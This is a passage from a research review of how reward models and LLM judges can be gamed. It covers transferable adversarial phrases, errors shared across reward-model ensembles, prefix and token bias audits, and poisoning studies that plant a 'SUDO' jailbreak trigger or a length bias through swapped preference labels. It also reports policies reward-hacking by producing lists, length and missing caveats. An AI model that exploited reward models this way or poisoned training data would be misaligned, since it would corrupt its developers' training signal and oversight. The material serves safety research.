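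They repeated the experiment with replies in dialogues. They searched for phrases using 24 replies and tested them on 48 dialogues with six replies each, so the average rank without an attack is 3.5. For each task, they made one phrase targeting overall quality and another targeting a narrower quality, then tried the phrases on three other judges. The table gives average ranks with the full four-word phrase.

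| Quality scored | Rank without attack | FlanT5-xl (surrogate) | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 8.5 | 1.03 | 2.30 | 10.46 | 9.48 |
| Summaries, consistency | 8.5 | 1.71 | 7.82 | 10.07 | – |
| Dialogue, overall | 3.5 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 2.98 | 3.79 |
| Dialogue, continuity | 3.5 | unclear | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.86 |

The paper prints identical continuity figures for the surrogate and GPT-3.5. They are probably GPT-3.5's, because each could be an average of whole-number scores over 48 dialogues, and GPT-3.5 was the only judge that gave whole numbers.

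The paper's abstract describes transferred phrases that produce maximum scores whatever the text, which is true only of the most successful cases. The continuity phrase worked on all three targets. The phrase for overall summary quality worked on Llama 2 but made rankings worse on Mistral and GPT-3.5. There was hardly any transfer for summary consistency.

Ranks can also make a small increase in score look large. Llama 2's average score for the overall quality of replies rose from 2.32 to 3.09, far from the maximum, but the original scores were so close together that this put the attacked reply first almost every time. RL responds to the size of the increase, so a transfer study needs to report scores as well as ranks.

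Shorter phrases often transferred better. Using only the first word of the continuity phrase raised GPT-3.5's average from 3.02 to 4.85, while using all four words raised it to 4.32. With the phrase for overall dialogue quality, the first three words raised GPT-3.5's score from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding the fourth lowered it to 2.36. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases start to fit quirks of the surrogate model. The Mistral suffixes in *AnchorRep* show a similar pattern.

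### Absolute scores, pairwise comparisons and detection

The attack was much less effective when the surrogate compared two texts instead of scoring one. Raina and colleagues ran a separate search for this case, and the best four-word phrases raised the average probability that the surrogate would choose the attacked text from 50% to between 51.3% and 57.1%. These phrases had at most a mild effect on other judges.

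The judge may have resisted the attack because the researchers ran each comparison in both orders, so the phrase had to make it choose the first text in one run and the second in the other. To test this, they repeated the search with the attacked text always in the same position. The judge was only slightly more vulnerable, if at all, so most of its resistance must come from something else, perhaps from having an unmodified text to compare against.

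A scalar reward model learns from pairs but scores each response alone, which makes it more like the vulnerable kind of judge. It differs from both kinds in being trained specifically to score. Raina and colleagues attacked UniEval, a specialised scorer for summaries. Although they searched for phrases directly on UniEval, the phrase meant to raise overall quality lowered the average score from 0.80 to 0.73, and only the fluency score rose, from 0.74 to 0.77. Specialised scorers may be harder to attack, or this search may work poorly on them. TOMPA succeeded against leading reward models, so specialised training is not a general defence.

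The researchers also tried to detect attacks by flagging any text whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, was above a threshold. On test sets in which half the texts had the phrase, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of attacks caught, ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82. Flagging every text would give 0.67, so the detector was barely useful for some phrases. An attacker could also evade it by searching for fluent phrases. A perplexity filter is most likely to miss the phrases that add the least to a policy's KL penalty.

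### Later judges

The judges in that study were weak. On the overall quality of summaries, Mistral-7B's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.10, and GPT-3.5's at 0.53. Stronger judges have also been attacked successfully. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) attacked five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemma-3-27B, using 50 prompts per condition, with success rates of up to 73.8%. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compares 15 attacks and 8 defences and finds no consistent advantage for reasoning models or other stronger models. JudgeLM-13B, which was fine-tuned for judging, had the lowest average attack success rate. These two studies measure vulnerability more than transfer.

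*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures transfer between judge models. It trains a model to write preambles, texts that steer how a chatbot answers, using scores from the judge Command R+ as the reward. Three other judges also scored the resulting answers higher than answers from any other method tested. Human evaluators flagged these answers as attacked about as rarely as ordinary ones, whereas a universal-phrase attack went undetected only 4% of the time.

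A preamble changes the whole answer, so several judges may prefer the result partly because it is better, which would make this transfer less worrying. This explanation doesn't apply when a meaningless phrase is added to a fixed answer.

All three studies date from the first half of 2025, so they don't cover the current frontier models.

### Reward models that err together

Another way to estimate transfer between reward models is to ask whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that adding a text raises the score of reward model $i$ by

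$$\Delta_i = c + d_i$$

where $c$ is the part of the lift common to all the models and $d_i$ is specific to one model. If $c$ and $d_i$ are independent and normally distributed around zero across candidate texts, a text that raises the first model's score by $\Delta_1$ raises another model's by an average of

$$\rho\,\Delta_1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(d)}$$

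With $\rho = 0.3$, a text that adds 10 points on the source model adds about 3 on the target. If both models score the safe answer 4 points above the unsafe one, that text would raise the unsafe answer above the safe one on the source but not on the target.

Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, provide evidence about how much of their error the models share. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models from the same base model on the same data. The models in each group differed only in the fine-tuning seed, which determined the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. The researchers measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some experiments, they mislabelled 25% of the preference pairs to imitate human disagreement.

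They combined the scores in two cautious ways. One used the lowest score in the group, and the other subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the average. With best-of-$n$ sampling, neither showed any overoptimisation up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With RL, both also needed a small KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.01$. A single reward model needed $\beta = 0.2$, which noticeably reduced the quality of the final policy. Even models this similar must therefore have many errors they don't share.

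Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied pretraining as well. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, with almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. They then used one reward model to select the highest-scoring of several responses and scored that response with the others. Reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated it, while those from different runs gave it significantly lower scores. The difference persisted in the largest models, which had 3 billion parameters.

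Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. On a summarisation task with best-of-$n$ sampling, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Even reward models from different pretraining runs shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against an ensemble to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. The researchers suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same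 way when responses are far from their training data, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty.

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model and tracked its score. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and also examined how the policy's writing changed. They found less reward hacking when they used an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models than when they used PaLM 2, a general language model without that training. This supports Gao and colleagues' warning about correlation between reward models.

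Later work supports both findings. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three scoring heads on one shared network also reduce overoptimisation, so even slight differences between heads filter out some errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows theoretically that disagreement reveals only the errors specific to individual judges. In the formula above, subtracting one model's lift from another's cancels $c$, so no penalty for disagreement can remove it.

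By the same arithmetic, if $\rho = 0.3$ and an attacker searches for a text that raises the average score of five public reward models, about 68% of the lift is expected to transfer, compared with 30% when the search uses one model, because averaging cancels much of the model-specific part. However, this simple calculation can't explain why extra words sometimes reduced transfer in Raina and colleagues' experiment. Real searches seem to add features that raise the source model's score but lower the scores of other models.

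### Why some texts transfer

Shared pretraining is the explanation for transfer with the most direct support, since Eisenstein and colleagues changed only the pretraining seed. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) studies training in which a model grades its own answers. Attacks built on Llama-3.2-3B transferred to Llama-3.1-8B better than attacks built on Qwen2.5-7B did. But models in the same family usually also share a tokeniser and a chat format, so the difference may not come from pretraining. Sharing a family also doesn't guarantee transfer, as the failures between the two Llama 2 chatbots show.

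Preference data explain some common errors. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and RL greatly exaggerated both. The data can't directly explain the lists, which were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that after researchers added training pairs aimed at known exploits, a policy found mostly different ones. Changing the data can therefore change which exploits work, but these pairs were chosen to remove the old exploits. A cleaner test would train reward models from the same base model, each on an unrelated preference dataset, and compare their errors.

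Prompt format probably matters most for LLM judges. The strings that Li and colleagues found on a small Llama judge worked on the reward model LMUnit, even though the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. The most effective strings contained special tokens from Llama's chat format and an affirmative word. A model with a different chat format would process those tokens as ordinary characters or not recognise them.

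Inputs may also transfer because of their plain meaning. Raina and colleagues' phrases consist mostly of rare words of praise, and the first word of the continuity phrase describes the quality that the judge had to score. Different judges may respond to that phrase because they all treat it as a favourable verdict. Stock openers that many verifiers wrongly accept could work for a similar reason.

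### Few measurements between scalar reward models

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found only one direct test of transfer between scalar reward models. In that test, Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer involving one model and none between two others. Other tests may exist. By contrast, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 studies on the security of LLM judges.

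Tiwari and colleagues tested their optimised text on new problems but not on other models, and they used only eight solutions to optimise the text and eight to test it. They measured how far the tokens could move from their optimised values while the reward stayed high. This range was largest for the Qwen model, on which the text did not help with new problems. A stable effect on the original inputs therefore does not guarantee transfer to new problems, even within one model.

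To test transfer properly, researchers would take one fixed text that raises most scores on a source reward model, add it to a set of safe and unsafe responses, and score the same responses with several other reward models. Reward models use different scales, so researchers would have to measure each model's score increase in standard deviations of its ordinary scores. Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained models, which would let researchers vary the pretraining run, the preference data and the prompt format one at a time.

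## Audits of released reward models: which prefixes and words score high

In an audit, researchers score texts they chose in advance instead of searching for the worst case, so they can miss inputs that an attacker would find. But the texts are mostly ordinary words and sentences, which a policy can write with little KL penalty, and scoring them takes so little compute that researchers can repeat the audit on many reward models. Comparing the results helps show whether a bias comes from the preference data or from the base model, the pretrained language model that a developer turns into a reward model.

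### A sentence in front of an answer

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put short statements of identity, such as "I am a woman.", in front of responses. They trained their own reward models on public preference data. Each model takes a prompt and two responses as a single input and scores it once for each order of the responses. The higher-scoring order shows which response the model prefers.

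Auto-influence and cross-influence measure how prefixes bias a reward model. For auto-influence, the model compares two copies of the same answer with different prefixes. An unbiased model would choose each prefix half the time, and the winrate deviation is the distance from 50%. For cross-influence, one prefix goes before the better answer and another (or none) before the worse one. The accuracy deviation is the resulting change in how often the model ranks the pair correctly.

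The table gives results for a Llama 2 7B reward model trained on Reddit's legal advice forum, where upvotes determine which answer counts as better. Its accuracy without prefixes was 79%. The last three columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Sentence | Wins against the same answer with no prefix | Before the worse answer only | Before the better answer only | Before both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
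| "I am a man." | 93.0% | −3.7 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| "I am a woman." | 98.8% | −18.0 | +9.0 | −0.1 |
| "I am white." | 90.6% | −4.7 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| "I am hispanic." | 94.7% | −11.6 | +7.3 | +0.3 |
| "I am black." | 99.4% | −15.2 | +8.0 | −0.4 |

Each of the five sentences raised the same answer's score more than 90% of the time, so all five are nearly universal on this model. The win rate doesn't measure the size of the increase. "I am white." won 90.6% of comparisons but reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. "I am a woman." reduced accuracy to 61%, reversing at least 23% of the rankings that the model had got right. In those pairs, it raised the score by more than the gap between the two answers.

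Accuracy barely changed when both answers contained the same sentence. The sentence therefore works much like a uniform bonus to the score, so it can become common in a policy's outputs without changing which content scores higher.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the legal advice test with seven base models of 350 million to 13 billion parameters. All seven strongly favoured some prefixes over others. The average accuracy deviation for the gender prefixes ranged from 4.2 points for the smallest model, which was also the least accurate, to 13.9 points for GPT-J-6B. Results on three other Reddit forums were similar. In the worst case they describe, the Llama 2 7B model's accuracy on a human resources forum fell to 47% when "I am a man." was added before the better answer and "I am a woman." before the worse one.

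The direction of the bias depended on the preference data. Models trained on Reddit comments scored answers prefixed with "I am a woman." higher than those prefixed with "I am a man.", and scored both higher than answers with no prefix. Models trained on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, in which a language model wrote the responses, scored answers without a prefix highest. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a human-like statement looks unnatural in front of machine-written text.

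The researchers also asked each base model, before any reward training, which of two prefixed answers was better. The base models' preferences differed. For example, Flan-T5-Large preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After the models were trained on the same Reddit data, their preferences became similar, so the researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from the data.

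To reduce the bias, they made three copies of every training pair, put randomly chosen prefixes before the responses and kept the original labels. Prefixes then changed the accuracy of a retrained Llama 2 7B model much less, and its ordinary accuracy hardly fell. The model had learned to prefer answers with no prefix. Training on racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though less than training on gender prefixes did.

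### Every token as a complete answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten released reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a complete answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 tokens for each Gemma model and 128,000 for each Llama model. They also asked about the "best" and the "worst" thing ever.

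Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "felicity" and "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored "freedom" highest. Slurs and words for violence were at the bottom of the Gemma ranking, while fragments of computer code filled most of the bottom of the Llama ranking. The Llama model also gave "homosexuals" a lower score than "jihadists".

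The researchers compared the models with human judgements from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things and concepts. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$, where 1 means identical rankings) averaged 0.55 between pairs of reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. People ranked "Black people" at about 203 out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it at 6,591 on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness data cause the low ranking, because names of groups appear disproportionately in rejected responses. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

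On questions about the greatest or best thing, scores rose more steeply with a word's emotional value among positive words than among negative ones. On questions about the worst thing, scores varied more among negative words, although only five of the ten models showed this clearly. Annotators usually choose the better of two responses, so the researchers worry that reward models learn to distinguish among good answers better than among bad ones. One-word answers are weak evidence of this problem, which would matter for safety.

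A few tokens scored well on both the "best" and the "worst" question, including "sonder" and noncommittal words such as "depends" and "impossible". These are the closest the audit came to finding a word that scores well on any prompt. But they also make sense as cautious answers to a subjective question, so they may not score as well on requests for instructions or code.

Common words also tended to score higher, in all ten models on the "best" question, eight on "greatest" and seven on "worst". After the researchers accounted for the words' emotional value, the pattern held for two, five and eight models respectively. The bias is modest, but it favours words that a policy already writes often.

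Short additions can change scores much more. The Gemma model scored "LOVE" at 4.56 as an answer to the "greatest" question. In a separate gradient-guided search, the same word in bold markup scored 9.05.

The exhaustive test covers only complete answers, so it doesn't show whether a high-scoring token would help as the first word of a longer response. Researchers could test this by putting each of 128,000 tokens before 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers, which would take about 26 million scores. Tamber and colleagues' editing attacks were allowed up to about 39 million scores per model for each kind of edit, so an academic laboratory could run an exhaustive search for one-token universal prefixes.

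### What the base model passes on

A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026), tested the difference between "love" and "freedom" more systematically. It scored the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, using lists of words that psychologists had sorted into "agency" (such as success and ability) and "communion" (such as love and friendship). On positive questions, Llama models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On negative questions, the pattern reversed. The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43).

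The same difference already exists in the pretrained models, before anyone trains them on preferences. The pretrained Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words higher probability ranks than the pretrained Gemma 2 2B did on positive questions, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The instruction-tuned versions of the two models, which developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions, differed in the same way. To find out which words separate the instruction-tuned models most, the researchers used the formula for the best policy in reverse. For any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, there is a reward that would turn the first into the second:

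$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. The raw ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would write, so the score is the difference in log-probability multiplied by the average of the two models' probabilities. With the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B as the first model and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 shared tokens. "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of different sizes.

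Christian and colleagues trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings to separate the influence of the base model from that of the preference data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more in their experiments. The choice between two preference datasets made little difference. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

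Kumar and colleagues' models lost their initial differences after training on only about 10,000 comparisons per forum. Both results can be right if preference data override the base model mainly where the data are informative. Reddit votes apparently contain a consistent signal about first-person statements, but ordinary preference data rarely show whether freedom is better than love. If so, the base model matters most for unusual text, where adversarial prefixes are likely to be found.

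*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models that shared a base model but had different training data. Both have 435 million parameters and were released by OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One was trained on three datasets covering summaries, web answers and instructions. The other was trained on those three plus Anthropic's 160,800 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

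GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in the Anthropic data for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were intended targets, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were features the model might learn by accident. A regression estimated how many points each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points when the reward model was trained without the Anthropic data and raised it by 2.09 points when trained with it, while the effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. The choice of preference data can therefore determine whether a reward model penalizes or rewards harmlessness.

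After training, the reward model still disagreed with many of the human labels. It scored the response that annotators had rejected higher in 26% of pairs, including 8% that the earlier model had ranked correctly. Some of these may be labelling errors. Among pairs that both models ranked against the human label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time, compared with 86% among pairs that both models ranked correctly. Revel and colleagues also rewrote texts and found that a more positive tone often increased disagreement with the human labels.

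### Rewording both answers

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of change to both answers in most of its tests. If the change raises both scores equally, the ranking stays the same, so a reversal means the change affected one answer's score more than the other's.

One audit applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs, and tested ten leading reward models on the transformed pairs. Some transformations used fixed templates, such as ten quotation marks around the text or spaces around punctuation. Others imitated natural noise, with typos, paraphrases and repeated translation into Spanish and back. A third group targeted mathematics, code or safety.

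Accuracy fell for models of every type and size, sometimes below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the answer is always in a box in the correct solution and under a heading in the wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. The most accurate of the seven scalar models on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations, so a high leaderboard rank is weak evidence of robustness.

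Some transformations barely affected accuracy but still changed the scores drastically. RL could exploit these changes even though a test based on rankings would not detect them.

The researchers also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They added this penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average loss of accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. The model also became more robust to transformations other than paraphrasing, which suggests that developers can design a defence without anticipating every edit.

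### Thirteen ways for a polished answer to be wrong

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, which tests reward models on flaws in content that good presentation can hide. It has 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a "hacked" one, and the hacked answers cover 13 patterns in five groups. For 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then inserted one flaw into each answer while keeping its length and structure, and three law students checked the results. The other 419 pairs come from an earlier benchmark of general questions.

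The table shows how often each of eight released reward models preferred the sound answer in the 967 test pairs. "Surface" means fake or unsupported authority, and "sycophantic" means excessive agreement with the user or missing caveats. Hedge-stripping, which has its own column, is one of the three sycophantic patterns, in which the hacked answer omits appropriate caveats.

| Reward model | Surface | Broken reasoning | Sycophantic | Off-topic | Style over substance | Hedge stripping | All pairs |
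|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 57% | 74% | 83% | 52% | 76% | 71% | 68% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 90% | 66% | 63% | 52% | 79% | 74% | 70% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 55% | 84% | 65% | 89% | 80% | 21% | 74% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 78% | 89% | 82% | 81% | 84% | 76% | 83% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 84% | 79% | 79% | 47% | 72% | 57% | 71% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 81% | 79% | 74% | 54% | 76% | 40% | 72% |
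| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 72% | 84% | 86% | 92% | 84% | 63% | 84% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 84% | 81% | 83% | 67% | 88% | 77% | 80% |

Results vary widely between patterns, which the averages don't show. All eight models detected one of the two kinds of broken reasoning at least 87% of the time, but the other only 46% to 79% of the time. The failures also differ from model to model. The two 3-billion-parameter models are both built on Llama 3.2, yet one scored the sound answer higher in 21% of hedge-stripping pairs and the other in 76%. Models with the same base can therefore have different weaknesses, and differences in preference data or training method must account for much of this gap.

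These results concern whole answers, and each hacked answer is different. But a policy could leave out caveats on almost any prompt without using unusual tokens, and this would usually raise the score the GRM model gives on questions like these.

### Removing directions from the reward head

HARVE tries to correct such biases without retraining. It edits the reward head, the final linear layer that computes the score $r = w\cdot h$ from the internal state $h$ at the last token and a vector of weights $w$. The method has four steps:

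1. Choose the three or four professional patterns on which the reward model does worst.
2. For each pattern, find the training pairs in which the hacked answer scored higher, and average the difference between the internal states for the hacked and sound answers.
3. Find the subspace $S$ that these average differences span, and the matrix $P$ that projects any vector onto it.
4. Replace $w$ with $w' = w - \alpha P w$.

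Inside $S$, the new weights are $(1-\alpha)$ times the old ones, so $\alpha = 1$ removes the effect of those directions on the score. Liu and colleagues chose an $\alpha$ between 1.10 and 2.50 for each model, which reverses the bias, so the edited model penalises what it used to reward. At $\alpha = 1.25$, the penalty is a quarter as strong as the original reward, and at 2.50 it is one and a half times as strong.

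In the paper's detailed results, HARVE raised the average share of correct preferences from 62% to 86% on the patterns chosen for editing. The better of two fine-tuning methods reached 70%. The paper's summary gives a smaller improvement for HARVE, 21.1 points instead of 24. Liu and colleagues write that all eight models also improved on the other patterns, but their results show small declines for three of the models.

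The effect on a universal prefix would depend on how the prefix changes the internal state. If it adds a vector $d$, its lift changes from $w\cdot d$ to

$$w\cdot d - \alpha\,(Pw)\cdot d$$

If $d$ is perpendicular to $S$, the prefix keeps its full lift. $S$ has at most four dimensions, while the internal state has many more, so an attacker could probably find another direction that still works. Liu and colleagues did not attack the edited models or train policies against them.

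### Biases large enough to reverse a safety judgement

Liu and colleagues also used RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard set pairs a good answer in a plain style with a worse answer in a more elaborate one. On chat questions, the eight unedited reward models ranked only 17% to 55% of pairs correctly, so they often favoured the elaborate style over the better answer. On prompts that call for a refusal, they ranked 89% to 98% correctly. A style bias can thus reverse most judgements about chat but leave most judgements about harmful answers intact, presumably because the gap between safe and unsafe answers is much larger.

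Part of this resistance may come from a general preference for refusals. On prompts that look dangerous but deserve an answer, the models were right 45% to 86% of the time, and four of the eight scored below 58%. After the HARVE edit, accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal rose for seven models and fell from 92.6% to 90.1% for the smaller InternLM2 model. These percentages count reversals, so they don't show how much more an unsafe answer's score would have to rise to overtake a refusal's.

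By a rough estimate from Revel and colleagues' regression, an eloquent harmful text scores 1.28 points lower on average than a harmless, uneloquent one with the same other features in the reward model trained on Anthropic's data. In the version trained without that data, it scores 2.25 points higher. A modest bias towards style could therefore reverse a safety judgement in a reward model that has learned little about safety.

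Safety judgements are also sensitive to wording. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on general conversations and found that paraphrasing reduced its accuracy by 11.8 points on safety pairs, compared with 4.9 to 6.6 points in the other categories. The other transformations reduced accuracy on safety pairs by 9.1 points on average. One explanation is that the training data contained no explicit safety examples. Another is that the paraphrasing model softened some harmful answers, which would justify part of the drop in accuracy.

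Training on paraphrases reduced the total drop in accuracy on safety pairs from 9.2 to 5.8 points. But it also lowered accuracy on the original pairs, so the paraphrase-trained model ranked fewer of the transformed safety pairs correctly (73.1%) than the ordinary model did (75.3%).

Kumar and colleagues came closest to testing a fixed prefix on unsafe answers, using the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. Prefixes changed accuracy by about 10 points on average on the full Anthropic dataset, and by much less on the harmlessness part. This is encouraging, but many rejected answers in that data are only somewhat worse than the chosen ones, and statements of identity have no obvious connection to safety. A sentence claiming that the answer has passed a safety review would be a more demanding test.

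## Poisoning experiments: triggers planted through preference data

The prefixes in the audits raised scores by accident, mostly by similar amounts for good and bad answers. More dangerously, an attacker who corrupts the preference data can make one fixed text reverse a reward model's ranking of safe and unsafe answers. Poisoning experiments are the most direct demonstration that such a text can exist, although only in a reward model whose training data the attacker has corrupted.

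### A malicious annotator

When Anthropic collected its harmlessness data, the same annotator wrote each prompt and compared two responses to it for harmfulness. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered what a malicious annotator could do. The annotator writes a harmful request, adds a secret trigger such as "SUDO" at the end, and labels the more harmful of the two responses as preferred. If the attack works, anyone who knows the trigger can add it to a request and get a harmful answer from a chatbot that otherwise behaves safely.

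Rando and Tramèr simulated this by editing Anthropic's public data. In a random subset of the harmlessness pairs, they appended "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They fine-tuned 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on the chosen responses, turned them into reward models, and tested these on about 2,200 other pairs. The table shows the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer response higher.

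| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

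With 0.5% of the data poisoned (212 pairs), the trigger lowers accuracy from 75% to 44%, averaged over the two sizes. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changes even when 10% of the data is poisoned, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the attack.

The trigger is in the prompt, so it precedes both responses. If the trigger added the same bonus to each score, accuracy would stay near 75%. If it only made the rankings random, accuracy would fall to 50%. Accuracy below 50% means that the unsafe response outscores the safe one on most pairs. Reversing every ranking would give an accuracy of about 26%, so the reversal is nearly complete at a 5% poisoning rate. The pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently without the trigger tend to show the largest reversals.

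The choice of trigger made little difference. Six other strings also worked, including a single dollar sign and a row of question marks. Poisoning only prompts about murder was about as effective as poisoning random ones. With 1% of the data poisoned this way, accuracy with the trigger fell to 36%, even though the test prompts also covered other topics.

### Why RL needs about 5%

Rando and Tramèr then trained policies against the 7-billion-parameter reward models with PPO, the RL algorithm used in classic RLHF. Each policy answered 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. An unpoisoned reward model scored the answers, with the trigger removed from the prompt so it couldn't affect the score directly. With 4% of the pairs poisoned, the policies still answered safely. At 5%, or about 2,100 pairs, policies of both sizes gave harmful answers when the trigger was present, and at 10% the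 effect was stronger.

The reward model's accuracy doesn't explain this threshold, since it preferred the harmful response in about 70% of triggered pairs at 4% poison and 72% at 5%. The attack is difficult because the attacker doesn't control the responses during RL. The policy has to write a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reward it, and at 4% poison, 24 out of every 25 training prompts train the policy to answer safely. More poison gives the policy more triggered prompts to train on and makes the reward model favour harmful answers by a larger margin. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF is robust to some bad labels because honest annotators disagree so often.

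Longer training lowers the share of poisoned data the attack needs. With 3% poison, the attack failed after one pass through the prompts and worked after two, though less well than after one pass at 5%. The policy sees about 2,550 triggered prompts over two passes at 3%, more than the 2,100 in one pass at 5%. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen. But the reward model in the 3% run was also less completely reversed, with an accuracy of 38% compared with 28% in the 5% run, which could explain the weaker result.

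A narrower attack also needs less poisoned data. Targeting only the most harmful conversations about murder worked at a 3% poisoning rate, but the policy learned to comply mainly with requests on that topic.

All these runs assume that the developer reuses the reward model's prompts for RL. If RL used other prompts, the policy would never encounter the trigger, and the reward model's reversed rankings would have no effect on training. Rando and Tramèr didn't test this case. Separate prompts would probably be an easy defence against a trigger that ordinary users never type, but they would not help if the trigger were a common phrase or if the policy could write the trigger itself.

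### RankPoison: a trigger for longer answers

Many annotators can choose between responses but can't add words to the prompt. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, therefore limited their attacker to swapping labels. The trigger was something already in the data, a question beginning with "How", and the goal was longer answers, which cost more to generate. Their method, RankPoison, picks the labels to swap in three steps:

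1. Find pairs with the trigger in which the preferred response is the shorter one.
2. Keep the pairs whose two responses get similar scores from a clean reward model, so that swapping their labels does little damage to safety.
3. Among these, swap the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

They trained a reward model on the altered data and used it to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO. Compared with a policy trained on clean data, the poisoned policy gave longer answers to 70% of "How" questions and 54% of other questions. The average answer to a "How" question grew from 65 to 81 tokens.

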